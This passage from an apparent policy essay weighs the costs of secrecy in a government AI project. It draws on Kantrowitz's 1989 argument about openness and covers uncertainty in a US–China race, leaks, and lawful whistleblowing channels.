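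The benefit would probably be small at today's AI companies, whose managers are already willing to approve expensive and risky projects. It could matter more in a government AI project run by cautious officials. But a researcher there might also use the same secrecy to give a dangerous AI system internet access without telling the people responsible for safety. In the model, a failed trial hurts the researcher and manager, mainly through blame or damage to their careers. If an AI trial failed badly, it could also hurt people who had never heard of the project.

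Outside auditors may not make up for a manager who prefers not to know. Joseph and Poznansky quote a GAO official who said in 2001 that the office had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s.

### Kantrowitz on short-term gains and long-term decay

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in a 1989 essay, *The Weapon of Openness*, that a project that benefits from secrecy at first may suffer from it later. The essay compares open and secret ways of developing technology against a rival.

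Kantrowitz was most concerned about mistakes that powerful people have a reason to defend, perhaps because they approved the original plan. In open science, any expert can attack such a mistake in a journal or at a conference. Inside a secret project, a critic can't call on outside experts, so rank and influence are more likely to settle the dispute. Secrecy also hides waste and favoritism, and over time people learn they can get away with both.

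Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work well for a few years. When an open country suddenly becomes secretive in an emergency, its scientists still have the habits they learned in the open, and the emergency discourages them from abusing the secrecy for personal gain. That would explain the success of the Manhattan Project. He expected decay to set in if the secrecy outlasted the emergency.

Kantrowitz cited the National Security Agency's objections to public research on cryptography as evidence. The agency worried that a handful of academic mathematicians might reveal techniques that other countries' secret programs would miss. He asked whether American secret programs might be missing things too.

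That is a clever point, but his essay gives few examples and no measurements. The NSA is also a good counterexample, because it is widely thought to have known about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, years before academics published it, and by then the agency had worked in secret for decades. Many private companies also develop successful products in secret, though they eventually have to satisfy customers. To confirm his theory, someone would have to show that organizations get worse the longer they stay secret. Gross's study can't show this because the wartime orders lasted only about five years.

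Kantrowitz's argument gives less support to openness if AI develops as fast as Aschenbrenner expects. If the contest is decided within two or three years, a government could collect the early gains from secrecy before its institutions decayed much. But a mistake that people defend instead of correcting can do harm from the first day. Such mistakes can happen without years of institutional decline, as when the supervisors in Erwin ignored a yellow liquid.

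If the contest lasts longer, the argument favors secrecy rules with an end date. The wartime patent orders had no expiry date or right of appeal, and Congress added both after the war in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951.

### Guesswork and leaks in a race between states

Two further costs would matter especially in a race with China, and both are arguments, not measurements.

First, secrecy would force other governments to guess what American AI can do. Joseph and Poznansky note that most research on secrecy in international relations finds it harmful on balance, partly because it creates uncertainty between states. China might cut its own safety testing to catch up if it assumed that the United States was about to achieve a decisive military advantage. It might also underestimate American models and take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

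How much this uncertainty matters depends on how China would behave with better information. If Daniel Kokotajlo is right that rivals will race as hard as they can regardless, it would change little. Announcing an American breakthrough might frighten Beijing more than silence would. Private warnings about accidents, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed, would reduce some of the uncertainty.

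Allied governments can't tell their hospitals and banks how urgently to prepare for a new model if they don't know what it can do. The closest allies may get a private warning, as Britain did about the encryption discovery. Other countries would have to rely on whatever the companies and the American government chose to publish.

Second, secrecy might lead employees to leak what they could no longer report lawfully. An engineer who expects an official complaint to take years could instead send her files to a journalist in an afternoon. No law requires the journalist to weigh national security before sharing them, and a worried engineer may send far more than she needs to. Joseph and Poznansky observe that leakers have released large collections of documents without fully understanding the harm this could do.

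Agencies respond to the danger of leaks by letting fewer staff see important information. A bad leak at an AI project could therefore lead managers to divide the work more strictly, leaving fewer employees who know enough to recognize a safety problem. Each step is plausible, but the statistics on reprisals omit people who gave up on official channels, so they can't show how many leaks began that way.

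A little evidence suggests that agencies can encourage lawful reports without giving up secrecy. After the intelligence community's inspector general expanded training and outreach, employees made 14 disclosures to Congress in fiscal 2016, an increase of 127 percent, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Watchdog Reports Steady Rise in Whistleblower Activity* (2017). Requests for an outside review of individual complaints rose to 11. These numbers are tiny for such a large workforce, and nobody knows whether any of those employees would otherwise have gone to the press.
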